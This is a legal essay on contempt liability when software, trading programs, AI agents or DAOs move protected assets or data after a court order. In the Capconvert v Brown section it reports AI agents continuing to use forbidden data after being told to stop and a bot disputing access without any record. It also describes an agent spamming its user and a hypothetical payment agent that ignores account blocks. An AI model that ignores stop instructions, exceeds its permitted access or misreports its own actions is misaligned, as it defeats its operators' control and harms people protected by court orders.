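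The more serious contempt cases involve companies, because many courts read the word "individual" in section 362(k) as excluding them. In *Wedco* (2014), the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, knew that a manufacturer was bankrupt and had tried to switch its collection efforts to the debt's guarantors. Its computer sent the manufacturer a collection notice anyway. According to Kenter's *Computers Are People Too*, the Wyoming bankruptcy court rejected the defence of computer error but held that a company could not claim damages under section 362(k). The manufacturer could ask only for civil contempt, which is discretionary, and the court set another hearing to consider damages and mitigating factors. Kenter thought the court might then award nothing, because a phone call to the agency could have avoided the dispute.

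The IRS case went further. Staff in Birmingham, Alabama, had entered a code recording Jove Engineering's bankruptcy, but not the separate code that would have frozen collection. The IRS usually left the freeze off because the system was set up so that a freeze prevented staff from crediting later payments. The computers in Memphis then sent Jove a request for payment and two notices threatening to seize its property. The trial judge refused to find contempt, partly because no human being had acted willfully. Smith reversed that ruling because the IRS knew of the stay and intended the acts that violated it, which was enough for contempt whether or not any employee meant to violate the stay.

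A later Supreme Court decision, *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), may narrow this. The case concerned the order that discharges a bankrupt's debts, and the Court held that a court may find civil contempt only if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. Kahn (2024), in *In re Windstream Holdings, Inc*, applied that test to a company's claim that a competitor had violated the stay by advertising to its customers. The competitor avoided a sanction of about $19 million because it was doubtful whether the stay covered advertising at all. The test would probably not have helped the IRS, since nobody doubts that the stay forbids threats to seize property for an old debt. It protects a company that reasonably misreads the law, and a program's failure to detect a notice is not a misreading of the law.

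The stay forbids the creditor itself to collect, so the creditor is in much the same position as the respondent to a freezing order, whom English law also treats strictly. A bank that holds someone else's money is less like the creditor in these cases, because it is an outsider, and for outsiders English law still requires an intention to interfere with justice.

Suppose a bank's compliance officer reads a freezing order against Mike Hale, confirms that he has an account and enters the order under "Mike". The account is in the name of Michael Hale. A month later the payment software searches for orders against "Michael", finds none and sends his money abroad. If the bank argues that it had forgotten the order and so no longer knew of it, *Campion* is a good answer. But *Campion* does not show that the bank intended to help Hale, because the officer believed that the account was blocked and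 the software had no intentions. In England the bank should therefore not be in contempt. In an American federal court the claimant would still have to prove active concert with Hale, an issue that did not arise in the bankruptcy cases.

If the officer had never connected the order with an account, *Campion* would be a weaker case even on the question of knowledge, because the bank would have known that a court had frozen somebody's assets but not that the person was its customer.

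The reasoning in *Frazer* is easier to apply to an outsider. Suppose the claimant's lawyer rings the bank after Hale's first payment and says money is still leaving. A compliance officer who sees the block under "Mike", assumes all is well and does not search further is careless. An officer who suspects that Hale has a second record, but decides not to run a 30-second search because Hale is a good customer, is wilfully blind. An English court could infer from that decision that the officer meant the next payment to go through.

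## Quoine v B2C2: knowledge read from a program's design

When software automatically pays out frozen money, a court that needs to determine intent can look for a person behind the software, or it can treat the design of the company's systems as evidence of the company's own state of mind. Judges in Singapore took the first approach in a dispute about cryptocurrency trades, and some Australian judges took the second in a consumer protection case. Neither case involved a freezing order.

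### Thirteen trades in the night

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), it also did about 98 per cent of the market-making on the exchange, which means placing standing offers to buy and sell so that other customers can always trade. Its software set the prices of these offers by checking prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No error message appeared because someone had switched off the alert.

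Over the next six days, trading used up most of the existing orders. By the night of 19 April, so few were left that the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, an English trading company. Its program normally worked out prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of it, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it could keep running if there were no orders. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the two customers, Pulsar, owned only about 13.5 bitcoin.

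At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, although its terms said that a filled order was irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial and on appeal.

### The programmer's state of mind

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known but behaved unconscionably. The judges therefore had to decide what B2C2 knew about contracts that two programs had made without human involvement.

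The trial judge compared the program with a kitchen blender. To find out what someone meant a blender to do, a court would ask the person who put the ingredients in and switched it on. For a robot or a trading program, the judge thought a court should ask the programmer, who had caused it to work as it did.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. Chief Justice Menon, writing for the majority, reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer set it to do, so a court can work backwards from the trades to the programmer's reasons. The court can consider what the programmer knew from the time the program was written until the contract was made, as well as what "the person running the algorithm" knew. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that the exchange was failing and had left his program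 running to profit from it, the court would have taken that into account.

Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that nobody can attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a programmer "a la Nostradamus". Menon replied that the programmer need not foresee the particular mistake. The question was whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the fallback price, and had meant to take advantage of that. He had not; he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought trades at that price were unlikely. The majority gave no weight to his email as evidence of earlier knowledge, because he wrote it after the trades.

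The majority also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of their contracts. That holding was probably enough to defeat the stricter form of the defence, so the discussion of the programmer's knowledge mattered mainly to the more flexible form.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority's approach left out the circumstances at the time of the contract, which judges normally consider first. A trader who sees a price 250 times too high knows at once that something has gone wrong. Under the majority's approach, Boonen would have needed either to predict this particular failure or to believe that every trade at his fallback price must be a mistake.

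Mance instead asked what a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have thought. He found the answer in Boonen's email. He wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and did not think that people who use them accept the risk of every obvious malfunction.

Menon called this kind of hypothetical "wholly artificial". Both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the trades first. Mance answered that the law often asks what a reasonable person would have understood, including when it interprets contracts. His approach seems closer to what most people would call fair, but it makes automated trades less certain, since a party could reopen them whenever the price looked absurd afterwards. He tried to limit that risk by allowing cancellation only where it would not harm innocent third parties.

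### An order that arrives after the program

Suppose a developer finished a bank's payment program in 2023. In 2026 a court freezes Hale's assets, and the order reaches the bank at 10.00. At 10.40 the program sends a payment abroad that Hale had scheduled the week before. The bank might rely on *Quoine* to argue that only the developer's knowledge matters and that the developer has never heard of Hale, although English courts don't have to follow a Singapore decision on contracts.

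This argument would nearly always succeed, because companies write their software before the orders arrive. To defeat it, the claimant would have to show that the developer predicted Hale's order three years before it was made, or knew that every payment the program made would breach some order. The developer may also have worked for an outside supplier and not know which bank is using the program.

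The majority's reasons do not really support such a result. Menon relied on both traders having agreed to deal through programs, whereas a claimant who obtains a freezing order has never agreed that the bank may pay its customers without checking. The trial judge's blender analogy also weighs against relying on the developer's knowledge. Boonen's program took its prices from the exchange, but a bank's staff typically give its program the list of blocked accounts. In the analogy, the staff put in the ingredients, so their knowledge matters more than the developer's.

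Extending the period up to the transaction solves part of the problem. If the manager who runs the payment program reads the order at 10.05, sees that Hale's payment is due, and leaves the program running to please Hale, the manager's knowledge counts under *Quoine* even though the developer knew nothing about the order.

The longer period does not help the claimant if a compliance officer reads the order at 10.05 and the payments manager never hears of it. The compliance officer may not be "the person running the algorithm", so the claimant must still answer the question in *Meridian* of whose knowledge counts as the company's. If nobody reads the order before 10.40, no human knew of it during the relevant period. The majority allowed constructive knowledge in the more flexible form of the defence, but only together with unconscionable conduct.

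Mance's test would create a different difficulty, because it would treat the bank as knowing of every clear order that reached the building, even one that nobody had opened. Any reasonable banker who saw the order and the payment side by side would realise that the order forbade the payment. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is that a trader gives back a windfall, but in contempt proceedings it would remove the protection that *Z Ltd* gives to careless banks. Mance's remedy also depended on being able to reverse the trades, and Barclays could not reverse Doveblue's payments.

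Mance's approach is more useful for what happens after somebody notices. He thought it unconscionable to keep the benefit of an obvious error once it had come to light. If a bank employee finds Hale's payment at 11.00, that doesn't change what anyone knew at 10.40, but the bank can still try to recall the money and stop the payment due at noon. If the employee does neither, a court can judge that decision on the employee's actual knowledge.

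### When the program is not deterministic

The Singapore Court of Appeal confined its rule to deterministic programs, which it described in two ways as if they meant the same thing: the program always gives the same output for the same input, and it cannot develop its own responses. A language model can fit the first description but not the second, because an engineer can often set it to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, although nobody wrote that answer or could have predicted it. The majority's reasoning depends on the second description, because a court can learn from the programmer why a program did something only if the programmer decided that it should.

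The trial judge expected the law to develop further for any computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the law of mistake in Singapore, examines whose mental state matters when such a program makes a contract without human involvement at the time. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the lack of a human mind need not be an obstacle, because legal intent has never been simply a record of someone's thoughts, and courts routinely infer or impute it to serve the purposes of a particular law. Their argument describes much of contract and company law well, but it is less help to a claimant who has to prove a third party's actual intention in English contempt proceedings.

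If a bank uses an AI agent to make payments, the developer's intentions explain less about any single payment, and the people who deploy and supervise the agent matter more. They choose its instructions, its access to accounts and whether a separate fixed rule can stop it. Suppose the bank's tests show that the agent ignores an account block once in every 200 attempts, and the bank uses it anyway. The managers know that it will probably make a forbidden payment eventually, but not that it will make Hale's. An English court would probably call that recklessness.

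### Reading intention from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, thinks courts often do not need to find the right individual. Under her model, which she calls systems intentionality, a company shows what it knows and intends through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses, which may differ from those in its manuals.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, compares a company's system to a cake recipe. An observer can tell that a cook following the recipe means to bake a cake and knows the main steps, even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper beats the eggs while thinking about something else. A company's system likewise shows at least that the company means to carry out the steps in it. Whether the company also intends a particular result depends on the system's features.

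Missing steps can also be evidence of intent. If a cook claims to be making a classic cake but keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, the obvious conclusion is that the cook wants pancakes. Bant would let the cook argue that the food processor broke or that a relative sabotaged the mixture, but the cook would have to prove it. She applies the same reasoning to automated systems, where the default settings can show what the company preferred.

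This approach avoids some of the problems with *Quoine*. A court would not need to trace a developer who left years ago, and the company could not defend itself by showing that each employee knew only a fragment. But the court might find a purpose where there was only neglect. Large organisations keep many bad systems because nobody has the time or budget to replace them, so a system can produce the same bad result for years without anyone wanting it.

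### The college that removed two checks

The High Court of Australia considered the model in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses. The government paid each student's fees directly to the college, and the student then owed the government that amount plus a 20 per cent loan charge. The debt arose soon after a fixed date in each unit of study, even if the student was unsuitable or had not understood that they were enrolled.

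The college knew of this risk, including the risk of misconduct by its recruiting agents, and had two controls that reduced it. Between 7 September and 18 December 2015 it enrolled students without these controls. According to the court's summary for this appeal and the related *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the judges held that this system of conduct was unconscionable under Australian consumer law and that Mr Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, was knowingly concerned in it.

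Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, separately used reasoning like Bant's and cited her work. Gordon wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". Edelman preferred the term "systems liability" and referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. Bant thinks this reference to senior people could be too narrow, because a company might escape liability by saying that its senior officers had not noticed a long-standing practice.

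Accounts differ slightly on how many other judges supported the approach. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning, which would make four judges in favour of some version of the approach. Bant, despite having good reason to claim a majority, says only that their endorsement is "arguable". Neither lists the remaining three judges, Gageler, Gleeson and Jagot, as supporters. It is therefore safer to say that two judges clearly adopted the approach than that the court did.

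The court also continued to use ordinary attribution, finding the parent company liable because Wills's knowledge and conduct counted as the parent's. Wills knew the essential facts, so the case did not involve a system doing something that no senior person understood.

It is not yet clear how far later courts will take the idea. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Noumi Limited (No 7)* (2026) cites *Productivity Partners*, but the citation alone does not show that the court used the systems approach. *Productivity Partners* is also an authority on people who take part in another's breach, and *Noumi* cites *Yorke v Lucas*, a leading case on that subject, as well.

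Cheong argues that English courts have already begun to reason in a similar way, without saying so, when deciding whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary's business. But those are negligence cases, so they show at most that English judges are willing to examine how a company organises itself.

### A payment system that cannot receive an order

Suppose a payment company's software accepts instructions only from customers, the company publishes no address for court orders, and its staff cannot block an account. On Bant's model, the company knows this because it is a basic feature of the system it runs. Its intention would depend on the rest of the design. If the software can stop a payment when a customer owes fees or reports a stolen card, the company could evidently have built a block for court orders too. It might plausibly say that nobody had thought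 of court orders before the first one arrived, but that would be much harder to believe after five orders had failed in the same way and the company had changed nothing.

The *Quoine* majority's question would usually favour the company. Most people use a payment service for ordinary payments, so its developers would not have known that only people evading a court would use it. An internal memo that described the service as "court-proof" and proposed advertising it to people with judgments against them would be strong evidence that the company meant to help people evade courts.

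In English contempt proceedings, the design would be useful evidence but probably not enough. Bant would require the company to prove that the missing block was a mistake, whereas in England the burden of proof stays on the claimant. The design also shows only the company's general attitude to court orders, not whether anyone there knew of the order against Hale. A claimant could establish that knowledge by handing the order to a director in person. But if the director could not stop Hale's payment that afternoon without shutting down the service for everyone, a judge might hesitate to say that she had wilfully helped him.

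Her position would be worse if a second order arrived a month later, against another customer, after she had rejected an engineer's offer to add a block in two days. If the judge asked why she had refused and she answered that customers liked a service no court could interrupt, the claimant would have good evidence of the stubborn indifference that Eveleigh described in *Z Ltd*.

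## Capconvert v. Brown: AI agents that kept running after the order

Benjamin Brown knew about the court order against him and, by his own account, told his AI agent to stop working. The agent kept using the data the order protected. In July 2026 a magistrate judge in the federal court for the Northern District of California still found that he had violated the order. The dispute, which was about trade secrets, raised the question of what a person under an order must do about software that is already running. The same question will arise with freezing orders.

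### The former employee and his new company

Brown is a former employee of Capconvert, a search marketing agency. According to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), Capconvert alleges that he secretly began developing a competitor, Signyl, while still an employee, and that he and Signyl used Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's machine learning models.

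Capconvert sued both defendants in March 2026 and soon obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that keeps things as they are until the court can hear fuller argument. The order barred the defendants from "interacting with, using, disclosing, or making available" any Capconvert information. The same ban covered any bots or AI agents developed, trained or prompted using that information or with reference to it.

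Brown may have had trouble with the agents before the lawsuit. Tushnet (2026), in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*, describes a document in the court record that appears to be a prompt to an AI agent. It set out "the most important rule you have" and said the agent had broken that rule on 26 February, nearly destroying Brown's career. Brown said he wanted to make clear to any agent he worked with that it must not open Capconvert's files. Another bot allegedly "disputed" that any such access had occurred. Neither statement proves much, because a language model can produce a plausible account of what it did without checking any record.

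On 26 May the court granted a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until trial. Signyl was only a couple of months old and had not yet taken any business from Capconvert, but the court thought Signyl was likely to cause it harm later. The judge was not concerned that an injunction might shut Signyl down, since it had no clients and little business to lose.

### Why a typed instruction may not be enough

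Capconvert also asked the court to consider holding the defendants in contempt of the temporary order. Its expert said that the AI assistants used to develop Signyl's models still had access to Capconvert's information after the order. Brown admitted that the agents had continued to use the information, but denied that this was his own "affirmative use". He said he had given the agent two instructions after the order, "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS". He attributed the continued use to a "background process remaining alive".

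A cron, or cron job, is a task that a computer starts at set times. The name comes from a program on Unix-type systems that reads a list of commands and their times. An entry beginning `30 5 * * *`, for example, starts a command at 5.30 every morning. An AI agent can use a schedule like this to work while its owner is asleep. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had an agent called OpenClaw send him a news digest at 5.30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages.

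A background process is a program that runs without a window on the screen. Once cron has started one, it runs largely independently of cron. If Boyd had deleted the schedule at 5.31, the run that began at 5.30 could have continued, and if he had ended that run but kept the schedule, the computer would have started another the next morning.

Typing an instruction to an agent adds more ways to fail. The language model has to interpret the message and produce the right commands, and the software around the model needs permission to carry them out. If several agents are running, the message may reach only one of them. Experiments have also shown that agents can lose instructions during long tasks. A person who wants to be sure an instruction takes effect therefore has to do more than type it.

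| Step | What it should stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop | The agent's current task, if it complies | Other agents and scheduled jobs |
| Delete the scheduled job | Future runs | A run already in progress |
| End the running process | The current run | The schedule, which can start another |
| Withdraw access to the files | Further reading of those files | Work on copies the agent has already made |

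It is unclear which of these failures, if any, happened at Signyl. Brown also described the later activity as "stop-work and residual self-audit artifacts", which may mean that the agent was going through its files to check what it had used. If so, the check itself involved opening Capconvert's data.

### The ruling of 28 July

The magistrate judge held that Brown had a duty not to use any agent that had previously used Capconvert's data, and that he used one anyway. The judge said Brown's distinction between his own conduct and the agent's "rings hollow".

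Brown also said that he was "merely a lay person". The judge found nothing in the record to suggest that Brown had asked a technical expert whether his way of complying would work. The judge thought it "self-evidently problematic" for Brown to defend himself with a technical argument while admitting that he had no technical expertise.

This seems fair to Brown. Someone without technical training may not know how to find a background process, but they can ask somebody who does. If Brown believed the prompt's account of 26 February, he also had a particular reason to doubt that an agent would follow his instructions, although Faegre Drinker does not list this among the judge's reasons.

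The ruling did not hold the defendants in contempt. Faegre Drinker reports a finding that they violated the temporary order, but no penalty. Capconvert had asked for an order to show cause, which requires a party to explain why the court should not hold it in contempt. The firm reports that the judge "also" granted such an order because the defendants had resisted an examination of one of Brown's devices, which the temporary order required. The word "also" suggests that the judge granted the request about the agents too, but the firm does not expressly say so. No court appears to have published a decision on contempt in the case by early December 2026.

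Courts often issue an order to show cause before deciding on contempt. Another federal court in California issued one in April 2026 against a franchisor that had failed to release $406,958 to a hotel business, according to Lathrop GPM's *california federal court orders hospitality franchisor to show cause regarding civil contempt*. Courts can also refuse to issue one, as in *Eaconomy v. Auvoria Prime*, a trade secrets case about a 2020 temporary order, where the *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Show Cause* ended the claimant's attempt at that stage. In Brown's case, the trial judge would ordinarily make the final decision, because a federal magistrate judge usually certifies the facts of a suspected civil contempt instead of deciding it.

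Brown's two messages could still help him at that point. Federal courts in California generally treat civil contempt as a failure to take all reasonable steps within a party's power to comply. A party can be in contempt without meaning to disobey, so Brown's good intentions would not be a complete defence. A person who sent the messages and then had an expert check the computer would be in a much stronger position than one who only sent them.

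### The duty to make it stop

The order was against Brown, who plainly knew about it, and his defence depended on having acted on it. The only issue was whether he had done what it required, so nobody had to decide whether his agent had notice. That makes his case simpler than *Campion*, where staff had read the notice but the software could not find it again.

Brown's defence resembles the one that failed for the English concrete companies, whose employees had disobeyed instructions. The defence is weaker for Brown than for an employer, because an employee is a separate person who can decide to disobey and whom a court can punish for it. A court cannot punish an AI agent, so if telling it to stop were a complete defence, nobody would be responsible for what it did next.

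The ruling's scope is less certain. It may mean only that Brown kept using agents he should have given up. Faegre Drinker reads it more widely, warning that courts may treat even "residual" or "background" activity by an agent as a violation by its owner. The wider reading fits the judge's rejection of Brown's explanation, but Brown had offered little evidence for that explanation. A court would have a better reason to separate the owner's conduct from the agent's if the defendant had hired an expert, ended every process the expert could find and still missed one. A magistrate judge in a trial court issued the ruling, so other judges do not have to follow it.

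The wider reading could be harsh in the first few minutes after an order arrives. If an order reaches a respondent at 10.00 and a scheduled job opens a protected file at 10.01, the respondent may have violated the order before it could act. A court that asks about reasonable steps would be unlikely to find contempt. If the same job runs the next morning, the respondent has had almost a day to find it. If the job is still running after a week and the respondent has not consulted an expert, the respondent would find it difficult to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

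An English court would ask whether the breach was deliberate. Brown could not claim that nobody knew about the order, as the trading company in the earlier example could when the order sat in its unread mailbox. He had set up the agents, knew what the court had forbidden and relied on a typed message to stop them. He could argue that the later access was inadvertent, but an English judge might well treat his decision to leave the system running as deliberate and consider the messages when setting the penalty.

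A respondent also has to be careful about how they stop an agent. Wiping the computer could destroy evidence, and Brown had been ordered to allow the examination of a device. It would be safer to withdraw the agent's access to the data, end its processes and schedules, and keep the logs that show when each step took effect. Faegre Drinker recommends that parties consider hiring technical consultants to verify and document their compliance.

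### How the order's wording helped

The temporary order barred the defendants from using any bot that somebody had developed, trained or prompted using Capconvert's information, even for unrelated tasks. For example, if Brown had asked an agent in February to compare Signyl's prices with a confidential Capconvert price list, this wording would bar him from using the same agent in April to write a birthday invitation.

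The order banned the bots themselves, which made a violation easier to prove. Capconvert only had to show that Brown had kept using an agent whose history brought it under the ban. If the order had forbidden only the use of Capconvert's information, Capconvert might have had to show which files each agent opened and when, and Brown could have disputed whether a background process amounted to "use" by him.

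The wording also has weaknesses. It barred the defendants from "interacting with" a covered bot, so on a literal reading Brown broke the order by typing "Stop working". No sensible judge would punish him for that, but an exception for shutting the agents down would have made this clear. It is also unclear which bots the order covers. If an agent runs on a commercial language model and Brown starts a new session with no memory of the old one, he could argue that this is a new bot that nobody has prompted with Capconvert's data. Capconvert could reply that a new session with access to the same folder is the same agent in practice.

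Courts usually direct injunctions at people. In November 2025, for example, another judge in the same district restrained OpenAI and the other defendants in a dispute with the video company Cameo. The *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) extended to "all of their officers, directors, and employees". A party that leaves its software running can also violate an order worded this way, but the claimant has to persuade the court that the software's activity is the party's own.

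In a Kansas case, the parties disagreed about whether a court order's AI clause covered giving an AI agent access to files. Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark claim by Airbnb without a lawyer, was under a protective order, which limits what parties may do with confidential documents they receive in a lawsuit. The AI clause required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting those documents to an AI tool. Without doing so, he gave Codex, an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, access to a folder containing Airbnb's files. Tillman argued that he had not uploaded anything, because the files stayed on his own drive, but conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert's report. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that on 2 December the magistrate judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the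 files to it. An order that expressly mentioned access would have avoided the argument.

An injunction that explicitly covers AI agents still needs a legal basis. In March 2026, Amazon won an injunction barring Perplexity from entering Amazon's systems "using AI agents". According to Ballard Spahr (2026), it never took effect because of stays pending appeal. In August, the appeals court reversed it because Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under an anti-hacking statute.

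The most useful addition to a freezing order would probably be a requirement that the respondent disable, within 24 hours, every automated process able to move the frozen assets, and explain in a sworn statement how they did it. The ban on disposing of assets would still apply at once, but the respondent would know what the court expected them to do about software, and the claimant could check whether they had done it. The order would need to let permitted payments, such as living expenses, continue by another route.

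### When the agent belongs to a third party

Suppose Brown's AI agents ran on servers rented from a hosting company, and Capconvert emailed the company a copy of the order. The clause about bots would describe software on the company's machines, but that would not make the company a defendant. Rule 65 would bind the company only if it had actual notice of the order and acted in concert with Brown. The rule also binds a party's "agents", but that word refers to people or companies that act for the party, so hosting an AI agent would not by itself bring the company within the rule.

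The company could argue that it was not acting in concert with Brown merely by continuing to rent out the server. Capconvert would have a better case if it had identified the server and asked the company to suspend it. Its case would be much stronger if Brown had then asked the company to move the agents to an account under another name, and an employee who had read the order had helped him.

A bank with its own payment agent would be in a different position. Suppose that at 10.00 its compliance officer reads the order freezing Hale's assets, tells the agent to stop his payments and receives a reply that it has done so. At 10.40 a job that was already running sends £300,000 abroad. If Hale had been running the agent himself, his instruction would probably not have excused him, but the bank is a third party and its officer was trying to make the order work. Under *Z Ltd*, failing to check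 the agent's reply would be careless but ordinarily not contempt. In an American federal court, it would be hard to say that the bank was acting in concert with a customer whose payment it had tried to stop.

The officer's next decision could change that. If she discovers the payment at 11.00 and learns that another is due at noon, she knows the instruction has failed. Suspending the agent might delay payments for thousands of other customers, whereas Signyl had no clients to inconvenience, so she might have an honest reason to keep it running while engineers look for the fault. If they tell her they can block its access to Hale's account alone in five minutes, she no longer has that reason. If she then refuses, a court could infer that she meant the noon payment to go through.

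## Ooki DAO and Arbitrum DAO: orders posted online

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group of people who govern software and funds on a blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers) by voting, often under pseudonyms. Unlike a bank, it may have no staff to read a freezing order and stop the payment. In two American cases, lawyers delivered legal papers to a DAO by posting them on its website.

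### How a DAO holds and moves money

A DAO usually keeps its money in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release funds only under conditions written in their code. Its members hold tokens that carry votes, and many lend their votes to delegates who follow the DAO's business more closely. A proposal to spend money typically starts as a post on a forum. The members hold a preliminary poll, which moves no money, and then a binding vote on the blockchain. If the binding vote passes, the software makes the payment, often after a delay.

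Many DAOs also let someone intervene. Members may control administrator keys, which are secret codes for changing or pausing the programs, or elect a small committee with emergency powers. These people matter most to a claimant with a court order because they can stop a payment once they learn of the order.

### Ooki DAO: papers in a chat box

From 2019 a company called bZeroX ran software that let people bet borrowed money on the prices of cryptocurrencies. The company held administrator keys that let it change the software, suspend trading and control users' funds. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, passed the keys to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to use them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, alleged that the founders did this to make the business "enforcement-proof".

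The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered exchange. It found no address and nobody authorised to accept the papers, so it submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on the DAO's forum. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that opposed this method, described the chat box as a pop-up messenger that visitors opened by clicking an icon. The CFTC then asked the court to approve what it had done. A federal judge in San Francisco did so on 3 October, holding that the CFTC had served the DAO on 22 September (Orrick, 2022).

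The Fund and three other cryptocurrency industry groups asked Orrick to reconsider. They argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), Orrick answered that people controlled this technology. He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, so it could also sue the token holders as a group once they had the keys. He treated them as an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued under its own name without being registered as a company. He found it irrelevant that some holders had voted against a proposal or had not voted, because they shared the purpose of governing the DAO.

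The objectors also said the papers would not reach the right people. The DeFi Education Fund argued that the CFTC had to show that its method was likely to notify the token holders who voted, and that a chat box or forum post would not notify them. Orrick thought the CFTC's method would. California law requires a method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice", and the DAO offered the public no other way to contact it. Its members also used the forum to discuss proposals before voting on them, so at least some voters read it.

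Orrick also found that the DAO had actual notice. Members had discussed the lawsuit on the forum, the DAO's Twitter account had mentioned it, and national newspapers had covered it. He accepted that none of these facts was conclusive alone. The best evidence was a preliminary vote on how the DAO should respond, because anyone who voted must have known about the lawsuit. The industry groups' briefs are weaker evidence, since they show only that outsiders had heard of the case.

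At a hearing in December, the CFTC revealed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. The *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required the agency to serve them as well, which it did. Their lawyer said he was accepting the papers for them only as individuals and that neither man could vote his tokens any longer. Orrick called the extra step a "belt-and-suspenders procedure". He then held that service was complete as of 20 December, about three months later than the date in his first order. The later date made little difference in this lawsuit because nobody had appeared for the DAO. If the court had been serving a freezing order, the date could determine whether a payment in November was a breach.

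Ooki DAO never appeared in court. The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, treated its absence as a strategic decision because the DAO knew about the case. Judge Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently prohibited further violations. He also ordered the removal of the website, which he thought might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

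The decision on notice is of limited help with freezing orders because the CFTC was delivering a summons and complaint, which notify a defendant of a lawsuit but do not forbid a payment. Orrick also decided only that the DAO as a whole had notice. If the CFTC had wanted a particular token holder held in contempt for a later vote, it would have had to show what that person knew.

### Arbitrum DAO: a notice signed by lawyers

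In 2026 a similar question arose over money a DAO already held. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions outside the main Ethereum blockchain and records the results on it. Arbitrum DAO governs the network, and an elected Security Council can make emergency changes.

On 18 April an attacker stole tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a separate project. The thief was probably the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*, Arbitrum's Security Council froze part of the proceeds on 20 April by moving 30,766 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), worth about $71 million, to an address that nobody could empty without further action by the DAO. Five days later Aave Labs, which develops a lending service that lost money in the theft, and others proposed that the DAO release the ether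 to compensate the victims. A preliminary vote opened on 30 April.

On the same day, lawyers for several families signed a restraining notice addressed to Arbitrum DAO. North Korea owed the families hundreds of millions of dollars under American court judgments, and they argued that the ether belonged to North Korea because its hackers had stolen it. One of the lawyers, Charlie Gerstein, posted the notice on the DAO's forum on the evening of 1 May.

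The notice reproduced in Gerstein's post in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the forum discussion of the proposal, is signed by three lawyers and no judge. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports that the court's order authorising the lawyers to serve it was filed on 1 May, a day after the date on the notice. Some news reports described the notice itself as a court order freezing the money. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news service, reported that the federal court in Manhattan had "issued a restraining order" against the DAO.

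New York law lets a creditor who has won a judgment use a restraining notice to stop others from moving the debtor's property. The creditor's lawyer can issue the notice without first persuading a judge that the debtor owns the property, but "refusal or willful neglect" to obey it is still punishable as contempt. A delegate who dismissed Gerstein's post as an ordinary lawyer's letter would therefore have made much the same mistake as the bank in *Z Bank*, which thought an order could not affect it unless it was named or served.

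The notice quotes section 5222(b) of New York's procedural rules. For a third party that owes the debtor nothing, a restraining notice takes effect at service in either of two situations:

- The third party holds property and knows, or has reason to believe, that the debtor has an interest in it.
- The creditor has stated in the notice that the debtor has an interest in specified property that the third party holds.

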